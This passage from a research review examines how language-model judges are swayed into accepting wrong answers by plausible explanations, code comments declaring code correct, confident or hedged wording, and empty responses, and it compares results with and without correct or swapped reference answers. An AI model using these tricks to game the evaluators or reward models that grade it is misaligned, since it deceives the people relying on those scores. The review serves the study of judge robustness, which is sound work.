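To find out whether rhetoric mattered, Cai and colleagues had three language models rate the explanations for persuasive rhetoric on a scale from 1 to 5. Plain explanations and chains of thought scored about 1.5, and the averages for the 41 techniques ranged from 1.84 to 2.97. Across the techniques, this rating had zero correlation with how much rejection of wrong answers fell. Threats, the highest-rated technique, lowered rejection by 15.2 points, and packing in information, the lowest-rated, lowered it by 14.4. Endorsements by experts and by authorities lowered it by 13.9 and 11.8 points, close to the 12.7 for a plain explanation.

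The zero correlation is informative only within a narrow range. No technique averaged even 3 out of 5 for rhetoric, and the judges agreed poorly on which techniques worked best, so the ratings had little stable variation to predict. Every persuasive version also kept the evidence from the original reasoning. The experiment therefore suggests that rhetoric adds little to an explanation that is already plausible, but it doesn't show how a judge would respond to rhetoric without reasons.

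Plausible explanations raised the average rating of wrong answers more when the judge saw the answer and explanation as a single response, which is how candidates usually appear in practice. The increase was 0.20 to 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.14 in the main test, where the judge saw them as separate items.

### Judges that resisted

Twelve of the 14 judges became more willing to accept answers when shown plausible explanations. The exceptions, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, behaved differently from each other. Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected 61.5% of wrong answers without an explanation and between 63.5% and 67.7% with one. Its criterion moved by about +0.12 whether the explanation was plausible or empty, so the explanation's content seems to have had little influence.

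GPT-5.6 Luna got better at telling right answers from wrong ones when it saw explanations. Its d' rose by 0.50 with plain explanations and by 0.22 with chains of thought, but it also rose by 0.29 with empty explanations, so part of the gain didn't come from the explanations' content. Luna was also lenient to begin with, rejecting only 28.1% of wrong answers without an explanation and at most 39.3% with a plausible one. On separate questions about locating objects in images, plausible explanations made it accept more wrong answers, so its resistance to them may not be stable.

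In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) found a larger split between weak and strong judges. They had Qwen3-8B, a small open model, answer questions, and then showed ten judges the answers with and without its reasoning. The judges had no reference. The table covers four of the judges on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. Qwen3-8B answered 23% of these correctly. The paper gives errors as shares of all answers, and the table converts them into shares of the wrong or right answers.

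| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, without → with reasoning | Right answers rejected, without → with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% → 86% | 16% → 4% |
| GPT-4o | 30% → 29% | 11% → 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% → 23% | 9% → 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% → 8% | 9% → 44% |

The reasoning seems to have made the weak judge more lenient and the strong ones stricter. Tu and colleagues conclude that strong judges can partly use the reasoning as evidence, and that it helps them catch errors. Claude Sonnet 4.5's agreement with the correct labels did rise, from 75.8% to 84.0%, but 77% of the answers were wrong, so a judge could raise its agreement just by rejecting more answers. The published rates imply that Claude's criterion rose from −0.37 to +0.64 while its d' fell from 1.88 to 1.59. DeepSeek-V3.1's criterion rose from −0.62 to about 0.03, and its d' changed little, from 1.49 to 1.40.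 The sample has only 116 right answers, so the falls in d' are uncertain, but there is no sign that either judge got better at telling right answers from wrong ones on these questions.

Judges that are strict with a small model's reasoning may not be as strict with reasoning from a model that writes better. Tu and colleagues report that all the judges accepted more wrong answers after reading DeepSeek-V3.1's reasoning.

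The same study gives a real example of a judge whose accuracy rose while it caught fewer wrong answers. On a sample of 500 GSM8K word problems, Qwen3-8B as judge accepted 12 of the 30 wrong answers when it saw only the answer and 26 when it also saw the reasoning. Its accuracy still rose from 75.2% to 94.6%, because 94% of the answers were right and it rejected far fewer of them.

### Claims of authority and claims of correctness

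In 2024, Guiming Hardy Chen and colleagues reported in *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* that fake citations can influence an LLM judge's verdicts. Later experiments used a label or a sentence to claim expertise instead. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) attached source labels to pairs of answers to questions with no single right answer. Swapping the labels "expert" and "unknown" between the two answers shifted GPT-4o's verdicts by 18%, compared with 7% for "human" and "unknown". The judges' written justifications almost never mentioned the labels, so a developer reading them would probably miss the effect.

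Authority had much less influence on judgments of computer code, where an answer is right or wrong. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (Moon, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) used 200 beginner-level programming problems in each of five languages, with one correct and one incorrect solution to each problem, both written by humans. The researchers removed all comments from the code and then inserted a single comment, which does not affect how a program runs. The judges saw the task and the code, but no reference solution or test cases, and reasoned in writing before giving a verdict.

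One type of comment attributed the code to an expert. Another simply declared the code correct. The figures below are for Python.

| Judge | Wrong code rejected: no comment | Expert author | Declared correct | Right code accepted: no comment | Expert author | Declared correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.1% | 60.8% | 51.0% | 84.7% | 84.6% | 92.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 63.5% | 60.2% | 51.8% | 79.7% | 81.3% | 88.1% |
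| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80.7% | 81.3% | 65.3% | 64.2% | 63.2% | 82.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 83.5% | 83.5% | 58.1% | 49.0% | 46.2% | 83.3% |

The expert comment moved verdicts by at most about three points, and not always towards acceptance. The declaration of correctness lowered rejection of wrong code by 12 to 25 points and also increased acceptance of right code. These rates imply that the criterion fell by about 0.3 for Gemini and GPT-4o, 0.5 for Claude and 0.9 for Llama, while d' stayed level or rose slightly. The pattern resembles plausibility capture, although the declaration gave no reasons.

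Comments that attributed the code to a beginner had a larger effect than the expert comments. They lowered GPT-4o's acceptance rate for correct code by 4 to 6 points across the four languages in the paper's main results. The judge may already assume a competent author, in which case a claim of expertise adds little information and an admission of inexperience is more surprising. Moon and colleagues did not test that explanation.

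They also found effects that neither rhetoric nor reasoning explains well. For example, replacing meaningful variable names with random 24-letter strings made judges more likely to accept the code in about 80% of cases, even though this would make the code harder for a person to read.

### Confident falsehoods in debate

*When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Agarwal and Khanna, 2025) tested a judge on questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. One copy of a model explained the correct answer in neutral language, and another argued forcefully for a false answer. A third copy, acting as the judge, saw both answers in its prompt and chose between them without a reference identifying the correct one.

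The basic measure is the persuasion override rate, the share of questions on which the judge picks the false answer. Agarwal and Khanna also weight each choice by the judge's confidence, cᵢ, which here has nothing to do with the criterion c:

CW-POR = (sum of cᵢ over the questions the judge got wrong) / (sum of cᵢ over all questions)

Suppose a judge gets 20 of 100 questions wrong with confidence 0.9 and the other 80 right with confidence 0.6. The plain rate is 20%, but the weighted rate is 18/66, or about 27%. The weighted rate is higher when the judge is more confident in its mistakes than in its correct choices.

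The researchers tested five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and capped the answers at lengths from 30 to 300 words. For most of the models, the weighted rate was lowest at around 90 to 120 words. The researchers suggest that shorter answers gave the judge too little to go on and that longer ones contained more rhetoric, but they did not test this explanation separately.

The design can't show that the forceful style caused the errors, because the false answer was always forceful and the true one always neutral. A small model may pick a false answer because it learned the misconception, however mildly the answer is worded. Separating these explanations would require a neutral defence of the same false answer. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) has a similar problem in its test for confidence bias, which pairs assertive wrong answers with hedged right ones. If a judge prefers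 the wrong answer, it may be rewarding confidence, penalising hedging, or mistaken about the facts.

### Rhetoric or plausibility?

Hwang and colleagues found that sentences with no mathematical content could raise scores, whereas Cai and colleagues found that rhetoric made no difference on average. These results conflict less than they seem to, because both studies added persuasion to text that already gave reasons for the answer, and neither found a large additional effect. In the mathematics study, the strongest appeal raised scores by only about 3% on average, and the judges already gave the faulty solutions more than half marks.

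Other experiments also suggest that content affects judges more than style does. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) altered the written reasoning of web agents but left their actions unchanged, and found that invented signs of progress misled judges more than changes in presentation did. Tu and colleagues inserted true but irrelevant facts into reasoning to disrupt its flow, and nearly all their judges became more likely to reject the answer. Replacing those facts with false ones strengthened the effect. The judges therefore responded to the content of the reasoning, even if they often missed the error that mattered.

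Tone does seem to matter when the judge has less to check. *Style over Substance?* (2026) rewrote research papers to sound more or less confident without changing their scientific content, and this strongly and consistently affected reviews by language models. A paper under review has no final answer for the judge to verify, which may be why tone has more influence.

The code experiment is the main result that plausible reasons alone have difficulty explaining. A comment that declared the code correct moved the criterion about as far as JUPE's explanations did, and further for some judges. JUPE's empty explanation did not have this effect, but it was cautiously worded and never directly said the answer was right. A direct claim of correctness may therefore work as testimony, which a judge without a reference has some reason to consider if authors are usually honest. Flattery, pity and credentials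 seem to have weaker and less consistent effects than either apparent reasons or a direct claim.

No experiment in this section compares these influences on the same judges and items. A new experiment could show each judge a wrong answer alone, the same answer with a claim that it is correct, and the same answer with a plain explanation. If the claim alone produced most of the shift in judgments, plausible reasoning would matter less than Cai and colleagues suggest.

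### When the judge can already answer the question

Explanations might sway these judges only because the judges don't know the answer. On JUPE's main questions, the judges answered correctly just 52% of the time on average. The 70 easy questions are a test of this possibility, since the judges answered 93% of them correctly. They also rejected 84% of the deliberately wrong answers to these questions when no explanation came with them.

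With persuasive explanations, the rejection rate fell to 77%. Eleven of the 14 judges became worse at rejecting wrong answers, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, whose rate fell 6.2 points even though it had answered every question correctly. The average fall was about half as large as on the main set, so knowing the answer seems to protect judges only partly. This set had no plain or empty explanations, so it can't show which features of the text caused the fall.

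This is the closest any of these experiments comes to a judge with a reference. But a judge with a reference is given the answer, while a model that can answer a question when asked may not work out the answer before it judges someone else's. In the main test, Cai and colleagues set the proprietary judges to their lowest level of reasoning and asked for an immediate verdict. When they had judges reason first on the main questions, explanations still raised the ratings of wrong answers. Moon and colleagues leave open whether a reference would weaken or worsen the effects they found in code.

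## Experiments in which the judge holds a correct reference

A judge without a reference has to work out the correct answer before it can grade the candidate's, and many of the false acceptances described so far probably arose from that difficulty. A correct reference removes it. Several experiments measure how much error rates fall when the judge has a correct reference, and two others vary how confident the candidate sounds while keeping the reference in the prompt.

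### The same judges with and without a reference

Zhou and Lin (2026), in *JuryProbe*, had three small open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 3 12B) check short factual claims. Each judge saw the claims once without a reference and once with a trusted one. Zhou and Lin made the false claims by changing a number or a name in true ones. One false claim dates a film's release to 14 July 2013, where the reference gives 12 July. All three judges accepted it without the reference and rejected it with the reference. Of 300 claims with altered numbers, a majority of the judges accepted about 43% without references and none with them. References raised acceptance of the matching true claims from 58% to 100%.

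Those false claims are easy to catch because each differs from its reference in a single detail. A harder test used 190 false and 190 true scientific claims from the SciFact benchmark. The reference was either the passage marked as evidence in the benchmark or the full abstract of the published paper.

| | No reference | Marked evidence | Full abstract |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims accepted (Llama / Qwen / Gemma) | 23% / 10% / 43% | 7% / 1% / 6% | 6% / 2% / 6% |
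| True claims accepted (average) | 60% | 74% | 79% |
| False claims accepted by all three | 10 of 190 | 0 of 190 | 0 of 190 |
| Average correlation between the judges' errors | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.11 |

The judges accepted fewer false claims and more true ones. The averages imply that discriminability (d') rose from about 0.9 to 2.3 with the marked evidence and 2.5 with the abstract, while the criterion (c) became slightly stricter. By contrast, in the experiments of Cai and colleagues, explanations given to judges without a reference shifted the criterion and left d' roughly unchanged.

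The fall from 10 unanimous errors to none is less impressive than it looks. Zero out of 190 is still compatible with a true rate of about 1.6%. With the marked evidence, Qwen accepted only about 1% of the false claims, so the panel could have been unanimous on at most two of them. The judges' remaining errors were still correlated, so a second and third judge add less protection than independent judges would. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading models together provided about as much information as two independent votes.

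Without a reference, larger judges recognised more of the true claims but were no better at rejecting false ones. A panel of models with 27 to 72 billion parameters accepted 139 of the 190 true claims by majority, compared with 113 for the small panel. It also accepted 44 of the 190 false claims, compared with 40, and was unanimous on 21 of them. After the larger judges checked the accepted claims against the abstracts, only two false claims remained.

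Some of this improvement may come from the change in prompt. The judge had to decide whether a claim was factually correct when it had no reference, but only whether the claim was consistent with the reference when it had one, which is easier. Zhou and Lin therefore don't treat the comparison as isolating the cause. The claims were also single statements with no supporting argument, so the results show how often a judge errs when nobody is trying to persuade it.

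Other work agrees on the direction of the effect. Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, tested judges in three languages and varied whether the prompt contained a reference and where it appeared. Without a reference, the judges tended to credit wrong answers. Adding one changed as many as 85% of the verdicts in some settings, and the changes generally agreed with a sample of human judgments. The 85% is a maximum, so it shows how badly a judge can do without a reference but is weak evidence of the typical gain. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) likewise found that twelve judges rating single responses without a reference gave scores near the top of the scale.

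### Questions the judge cannot answer

A correct reference should help most where the judge doesn't know the answer. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested this in *No Free Labels* with 200 questions in mathematics, reasoning, business and finance. Six models answered every question, three human analysts labelled each response, and the researchers dropped the 13% of cases without a clear consensus. Five of the models then served as judges, each grading the responses with no reference, with its own reference, and with one a person had written or corrected.

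The table splits the results by whether the judge had answered the question correctly when it was a candidate. The numbers measure agreement with the human labels, where 1 is perfect agreement. They appear to be corrected for chance, because without a correction a judge that guessed between two labels would score about 0.5.

| Judge | Questions it answered correctly: no reference → own → human | Questions it got wrong: no reference → own → human |
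|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 → 0.52 → 0.59 | 0.21 → 0.24 → 0.67 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.62 → 0.54 → 0.74 | 0.21 → 0.34 → 0.72 |
| Phi-4 | 0.48 → 0.47 → 0.67 | 0.07 → 0.12 → 0.57 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 → 0.29 → 0.43 | 0.26 → 0.21 → 0.59 |

GPT-4o, Llama and Phi-4 graded poorly without a reference on questions they had got wrong. With a human-written reference, GPT-4o and Llama graded about as well as they did on questions they could answer, and Phi-4 closed most of the gap. References they wrote themselves helped little, as one would expect, since a model that gets a question wrong will often write a wrong reference for it. Qwen2.5 7B, a small model, agreed better with the human labels when it had human-written references than GPT-4o did with model-written ones.

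An overall average would hide most of this. GPT-4o had answered 75% of the mathematics and reasoning questions and 68% of the business questions correctly, so its failures in judging the rest have little effect on the average. These failures matter more when a judge grades a stronger model, because the judge could not have produced many of the answers itself.

Two features of the study limit how far its results apply to a judge that holds only a final answer. The human references contained complete worked solutions, so the judge could compare the candidate's reasoning with correct reasoning. The analysts also marked a response wrong if any part of it was wrong, which is a stricter standard than final-answer correctness. In addition, they could see the human references, which may have raised their agreement with judges that saw the same text.

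The references have to be right. Krumdick and colleagues checked the model-written references for 40 questions in MT-Bench, a widely used benchmark, and found 15 wrong or inconsistent. One gives the area of a triangle as 0 when it is 3.

### What the reference leaves open

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) compares a reference answer with other kinds of help. On 500 pairs of test items, the judge's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on right and on wrong answers) was 0.645 with no help, 0.852 with relevant background knowledge and 0.919 with the reference answer. With the reference, the judge faulted only 4.4% of the right answers, which implies that it missed about 12% of the wrong ones. The 4.4% is somewhat too favourable to the judge, because the right answers in this test repeated the reference and the judge could recognise them by matching words.

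The benefit also depends on the task having a single acceptable answer. In the same paper, a judge given a reference summary and asked to find errors in another summary flagged more correct sentences as errors. The increase was statistically significant under one scoring method (p = 0.047) but not under the other (p = 0.133). The paper concludes that a reference does harm when it is only one of many good outputs. This concern does not apply to questions like the pictures problem, where the only correct total is 41.

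A reference can even make a judge worse at finding errors that the reference doesn't mention. Zhou and Lin added to each of 300 true claims a statement that was wrong on its face, such as one that put two years in an impossible order. The reference supported the original claim but didn't mention the addition. Without references, the majority verdict accepted 4 of the 300 altered claims. With references, it accepted 42. It also accepted all 300 unaltered claims, up from about 55% without references.

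The wording of the prompt explains part of this. The judge had to decide whether the statement was consistent with the reference or contradicted it, and the attached nonsense did not contradict anything in the reference. Errors in a rationale often don't contradict the reference either. A reference containing only "41", for example, can't be used to check whether Peter drew 8 pictures. A judge meant to evaluate the whole response may overlook such errors because the conclusion matches.

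A poor reference can also lower the false-positive rate by leading judges to reject more claims overall, including true ones. In another test, a simple search program chose one sentence as the reference for each SciFact claim that the panel had already accepted. Although the program found relevant evidence for only 30% of the false claims, the share of false claims accepted fell from 21% to 1.6%, the same as with the full abstract. But the share of true claims accepted fell from 60% to 30%, compared with 51% with the abstract, because the judges had largely stopped accepting claims that the sentence didn't confirm. Counting only false acceptances would have missed this difference between the two references.

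### Confident and hedged wording

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) comes closer to testing persuasion. Only one of the two parts of its benchmark, EMBER, gives the judge a reference. In that part, five judges grade 2,000 short answers to factual questions. GPT-4 and Bing's chatbot wrote the answers, and people labelled them. The researchers prepared neutral, confident and hedged versions of each answer, and people checked that the changes read naturally.

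The published table reports accuracy separately for right and wrong answers. The results below are for GPT-4's answers (844 right and 156 wrong), with accuracy converted into errors.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted: neutral | Confident | Hedged | Right answers rejected: neutral | Confident | Hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 53.2% | 38.4% | 12.8% | 5.0% | 9.9% | 52.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 32.1% | 26.3% | 23.8% | 5.2% | 5.6% | 8.2% |
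| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 14.7% | 8.9% | 10.2% | 17.4% | 22.1% | 22.6% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 8.3% | 8.6% | 11.5% | 13.5% | 13.5% | 11.5% |
| GPT-4o | 17.9% | 16.7% | 11.4% | 7.3% | 8.8% | 26.3% |

Four of the five judges accepted fewer wrong answers when they were worded confidently, and GPT-4 Turbo's acceptance rate barely changed. On the chatbot's answers, three judges accepted fewer confident wrong answers than neutral ones, and the other two accepted at most 1.3 percentage points more, or about two answers out of 153.

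For GPT-4o, the published figures also allow a rough estimate of how large an increase in wrong acceptances the test could have missed. Across both sets of answers, confident wording led the judge to accept 7 wrong answers it had rejected and reject 12 it had accepted, out of 309. The acceptance rate therefore fell by 1.6 points. If the answers are independent, the 95% interval runs from a fall of about 4.4 points to a rise of about 1.1.

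Hedging had a much larger effect, mostly on right answers. GPT-4o rejected 7.3% of GPT-4's right answers when they were worded neutrally and 26.3% when they were hedged. Llama 3 8B's rejection rate rose from 5% to 52%. Both judges also rejected more wrong answers, so hedging mainly made them stricter, and GPT-4o's criterion rose by about 0.55. GPT-4o's d' fell from 2.4 to 1.8 on GPT-4's answers but hardly changed on the chatbot's, so it is unclear whether hedging also made it worse at telling right from wrong.

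This result is relevant to persuasion, although the error runs in the opposite direction. A judge that only compared the final answer with the reference would treat "Watson and Crick" and "I think it was Watson and Crick" alike. These judges did not, so wording can change how strictly a judge grades even when the prompt contains a correct reference. The experiment doesn't show that wording can make a judge much more likely to accept an answer. GPT-4 Turbo accepted more of GPT-4's answers, both right and wrong, when they were hedged, but the increase was at most about three points.

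Even with neutral wording, GPT-4o accepted 18% of GPT-4's wrong answers, which seems high for a judge that has the reference answer. Many of these answers may have disputable labels. In one of the paper's examples, the reference is "Rick" and the candidate names Rick Lincoln and the actor who plays him, yet the answer is labeled wrong. When people graded 100 of the answers against the same references, they agreed with the labels only 87% of the time, and the rate was almost the same for all three kinds of wording.

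In EMBER's other part, the judge chooses between a right and a wrong response to an instruction without a reference. Llama 3 8B chose the right response 77% of the time when both were worded neutrally, but only 52% of the time when the right response was hedged and the wrong one confident. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 93% to 90%. Because the judge had no reference, these results should not count as evidence that confidence overrides one.

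In *Confidence as a Tie-Breaker*, Datta and Baitalik (2026) ran a cleaner test of the same question with one judge, GPT-4o-mini. For each of 320 factual questions, they wrote assertive and hedged versions of the reference answer and a wrong alternative in English, Hindi, Bengali and Hinglish (a mixture of Hindi and English), which gave 5,120 items. The judge always saw the reference.

The judge graded 99.8% of the items correctly in both styles. Of its ten errors, seven came from a question where the reference was "Moon" and the supposedly wrong answer was "Luna". The other three were rejections of correct answers, according to the published acceptance rates. The judge therefore seems not to have accepted any clearly wrong answer in either style. The same 320 questions recur in every language, so the 5,120 items are not all independent, but the results still point to a very low rate of accepting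 such answers.

In a pilot with 80 items, by contrast, the judge accepted 95% of assertive right answers and only 60% of hedged ones. Datta and Baitalik traced at least part of this gap to unnatural Hindi sentences that the judge could have misread, and the gap disappeared after they rewrote the templates and enlarged the test. People checked EMBER's wording, so the same fault does not necessarily explain its results, but the pilot shows that badly written items can easily produce an apparent effect of hedging.

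When the judge compared two correct answers, it did favour the assertive one over the hedged one, choosing it in 1,276 of 1,280 pairs. When the assertive answer was wrong and the hedged one was right, it chose the wrong answer in only 2 of 1,280 pairs.

The two studies may be compatible if wording affects the judge's verdict only when it is unclear whether an answer matches the reference. Datta and Baitalik's items are single sentences that clearly either match the key or don't, while EMBER's are real model outputs with extra details and debatable labels, so the judge may rely more on their tone. This is a guess, because the studies also used different judges and prompts. One could test it with EMBER's data by separating the items on which human graders agree from those on which they disagree.

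### Accepting a response with no answer in it

Some failures by judges with a reference are unrelated to how convincing the response is. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that many verifiers given a correct reference sometimes accepted responses that contained no answer.

A judge that accepts such a response has failed to check whether it matches the reference. The response contains no final answer to compare, so rejecting it requires no knowledge of the subject. The judge may have based its verdict on the question and the reference while ignoring the content of the response, or it may have mistaken the opening of a solution for a complete one. Neither error is a case of persuasion, because the response makes no claim about the question and gives no reason to doubt the reference.

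The finding shows that we can't assume a judge is using the reference just because the prompt contains it. It doesn't show that the same judge would accept 31 when the reference answer is 41, because a wrong number openly contradicts the reference, while a careless reader might fill in the gap left by an empty response.

The error rates that Gupta and Joshi collect depend heavily on the test. Judges that held references had average false-positive rates from 6% (OpenAI's o1) to 81% (Llama 3 70B) on responses with no real content. The LLM judge described earlier, with a false-positive rate of at least 40% in mathematics, presumably held a reference too. AceMath-7B-RM had a false-positive rate of only 2% on artificially corrupted solutions, and a false-rejection rate of 39%, but it is a reward model, which usually scores solutions without an answer key. Another verifier in the survey explicitly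 had no reference, and it accepted 32% of wrong answers from weaker models and 83% from stronger ones.

The judges, questions and wrong answers all differ, so those numbers can't be used to rank these systems, and subtracting one from another doesn't give the value of a reference.

### Persuasive rationales under a correct reference

None of these experiments both gives the judge a correct reference and varies the rationale for a wrong answer, from no rationale to a persuasive one. Such a study may exist, but without it the size of the effect has to be inferred from experiments that each lack part of this design.

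The results on confident wording suggest that sounding sure adds few false acceptances, if any, when the judge has the reference answer. This evidence is weaker than it first appears, because rhetoric also added little in Cai and colleagues' experiments without a reference, where plausible reasons had most of the effect. EMBER's result would therefore be likely even if a good rationale could sway a judge with a reference. Datta and Baitalik's answers contained no reasons, so their results don't rule out that possibility either.

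Krumdick and colleagues used full responses, many of which probably included reasoning. With a human reference, GPT-4o's overall agreement with the analysts was 0.68 and Llama 3.3 70B's was 0.78, so many disagreements remained. The agreement score does not separate wrong responses that the judges accepted from right ones they rejected. The judges also did not see any response both with and without its reasoning, so the results can't show how many of the errors, if any, the reasoning caused.

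In Cai and colleagues' main test, supporting explanations lowered the criterion by about 0.4. If a rationale had the same effect on a judge with a reference and left its discriminability unchanged, a judge that accepts 0.1% of bare wrong answers would accept about 0.4% of those with rationales. A rate of 3% would become 7%, and GPT-4o's 18% on GPT-4's neutral answers in EMBER would become about 30%. On this rough projection, the shift would matter much more for a judge that already has trouble deciding what counts as a match than for one that compares clear answers reliably.

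The assumption could be wrong in either direction. A judge that actually compares the final answer with the key should not shift at all. But a rationale, unlike a confident tone, can lead the judge through a faulty calculation, which could lower d' as well as the criterion. Judges also do not always follow their key. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) reports that verdicts become unreliable when a swapped reference conflicts with the judge's parametric knowledge.

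When a short factual question has one clear correct answer, a capable judge probably rarely accepts a wrong answer just because it is worded confidently. The evidence doesn't support an estimate of how often this happens with long solutions or with answers whose match to the reference is debatable. I expect rationales to have some effect in those cases, mainly because hedging changed the verdicts of EMBER's judges so much even though they had the correct answer.

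## Experiments that give the judge a wrong reference

When the reference is correct, researchers can't tell whether a judge is following it or relying on its own answer, so some have replaced it with a wrong one.

These experiments count a verdict as right if it agrees with the reference in the prompt, even though that reference is false. A judge may be sensible to refuse to follow a false reference, but the same habit could lead it to accept a wrong answer when the reference is correct and the judge is mistaken.

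### Swapping the answer key

In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues took about 1,000 questions from each of three factual sets (NQ-Open, PopQA and SciQ, which covers science) and 452 from FreshQA, which includes questions whose answers change over time. They prepared false references in two ways. A random swap replaces the correct answer with another of the same type from the same set, so that Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book* becomes Bing Russell instead of Shere Khan. A plausible swap uses a believable wrong answer written by GPT-5, which the researchers kept only if none of the 13 judges considered it correct.

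For each question, a language model wrote one candidate giving the original answer and another giving the swapped one. This produces four pairings:

| Reference in the prompt | Candidate's answer | Verdict that follows the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Shere Khan | Shere Khan | Correct |
| Shere Khan | Bing Russell | Incorrect |
| Bing Russell | Shere Khan | Incorrect |
| Bing Russell | Bing Russell | Correct |

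The judge's accuracy with original references, ACC_o, is its average over the top two rows, and ACC_s is its average over the bottom two. The difference is the reference-polarity accuracy gap:

RPAG = ACC_o − ACC_s

The gap is 0 for a judge that always follows the reference and 100 points for one that ignores the reference and always grades by the true answer. A judge that is perfect with the original references but rejects everything under the swapped ones has a gap of 50 points, because half of those rejections are right.

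The table gives results for random swaps. The "thinking" models reason at length before they answer.

| Judge | SciQ accuracy, original → swapped | RPAG on SciQ | RPAG on NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.5% → 57.2% | 42.3 | 23.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 92.7% → 35.1% | 57.6 | 24.2 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 99.1% → 54.7% | 44.3 | 23.7 |
| Qwen-3-4B, thinking | 98.3% → 58.3% | 40.0 | 14.6 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% → 49.3% | 49.3 | 28.9 |
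| Qwen-3-30B, thinking | 99.0% → 85.2% | 13.8 | 7.2 |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% → 49.8% | 48.7 | 37.3 |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% → 95.3% | 2.3 | 2.8 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that greater model capacity does not solve the problem. This is true if capacity means only size. Qwen-2.5-72B has a larger gap on SciQ than Qwen-2.5-7B, and Qwen-3-30B has a larger gap than Qwen-3-4B on both sets.

More capable judges can still handle swapped references well. GPT-5's gap was at most 2.8 points on any of the four question sets with either kind of swap. On NQ-Open, swapped references reduced Qwen-3-30B's accuracy to 69.7%, but its thinking version's accuracy fell only to 91.5%. The larger of the thinking models also did better. However, asking GPT-4o to reason before its verdict widened its gap on SciQ, so not every form of reasoning helps.

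### Rejecting a match and accepting a contradiction

The results for each pairing show that GPT-4o judged answers systematically, although its accuracy of 49.8% looks like guessing. The next table shows how often judges accepted each kind of answer on SciQ, again with random swaps.

| Judge | Swapped reference: answer that matches it | Swapped reference: true answer, which contradicts it | Correct reference: wrong answer |
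|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.0% | 14.5% | 2.4% |
| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 8.2% | 4.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 47.1% | 76.9% | 14.5% |
| Qwen-3-4B | 18.3% | 8.8% | 1.4% |
| Qwen-3-4B, thinking | 92.7% | 76.0% | 3.3% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 14.7% | 16.1% | 2.6% |
| Qwen-3-30B, thinking | 94.4% | 25.4% | 1.4% |
| Average of all 13 judges | 42.3% | 31.0% | 5.7% |

With random swaps, the judges rejected answers that matched the reference 58% of the time on average, and accepted answers that contradicted it 31% of the time. The second error matters more for persuasion, because it corresponds to accepting a wrong answer when the reference is correct.

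GPT-4o rejected about 86% of answers whether they matched the swapped reference or contradicted it. A judge grading only by its own knowledge would have accepted the true answers. GPT-4o seems to have accepted an answer only if it agreed with both the reference and its own knowledge, which was impossible when the two conflicted.

The thinking version of Qwen-3-4B came closer to accepting any answer that agreed with either the reference or its own knowledge. It accepted 93% of the false answers that matched the reference and 76% of the true answers that contradicted it. Among the judges in this table, only Qwen-2.5-72B clearly preferred its own knowledge, accepting true answers much more often than false answers that matched the reference.

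RPAG does not capture these differences. GPT-4o and the thinking Qwen-3-4B have similar gaps on SciQ, 48.7 and 40.0 points. But their acceptance rates under swapped references imply that GPT-4o is very strict, with a criterion (c) of about +1.07, and that Qwen is very lenient, with a c of about −1.08. Their discriminability (d') also differs, at about 0 for GPT-4o and about 0.75 for Qwen.

A judge that accepts agreement with either source can accept a wrong answer that it happens to believe, whereas one that requires agreement with both will usually reject that answer because it doesn't match the correct reference. Thinking therefore made this error more common in Qwen, even though it improved overall accuracy. On NQ-Open, the share of answers contradicting the reference that were accepted rose from 5.1% to 29.3% for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 11.3% to 16.4% for the larger one.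 On PopQA and FreshQA, the smaller model also accepted more of these answers, but the larger model's rate barely changed.

Besides the judge's knowledge, extra text in the candidates could explain some of the acceptances. The prompts for writing candidates asked for a paragraph of two to five sentences when the answer was the original one, but a single sentence when it was the swapped one, so an answer that contradicted a swapped reference usually came with more text. The experiment has no bare answers for comparison. RPAG itself avoids this problem, because the judge sees the same two candidates under both references.

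Plausible swaps reverse which of the two errors is more common. On SciQ, the judges on average rejected only 12% of answers that matched the swapped reference and accepted 28% that contradicted it. But they also accepted an average of 14% of the plausible wrong answers when the reference was correct. That average includes 53.5% for Llama 3.1 8B and about 1% each for GPT-4o and GPT-5.

These acceptances under a correct reference are ordinary false acceptances. Persuasion doesn't explain them well, since the candidates were single sentences that nobody had written to persuade. Neither does the judges' knowledge, since every judge had declined to call those answers correct when asked directly. The weaker judges may have been lenient about what counted as a match. Some of the supposedly wrong answers may also be partly right, although the researchers checked the items by hand.

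### How strongly the judge disbelieves the reference

Lee and colleagues attribute the failures to over-reliance on parametric knowledge. They read 50 cases in which GPT-4o had given the right verdict under a random swap but changed it after being told to reason in writing. In all 50, it explicitly favored its own knowledge over the reference. In one, GPT-4o wrote that the answer repeated the "incorrect entity" and named Shere Khan as the correct answer. The researchers chose cases that had gone wrong, so the sample shows one way the error happens but not how often.

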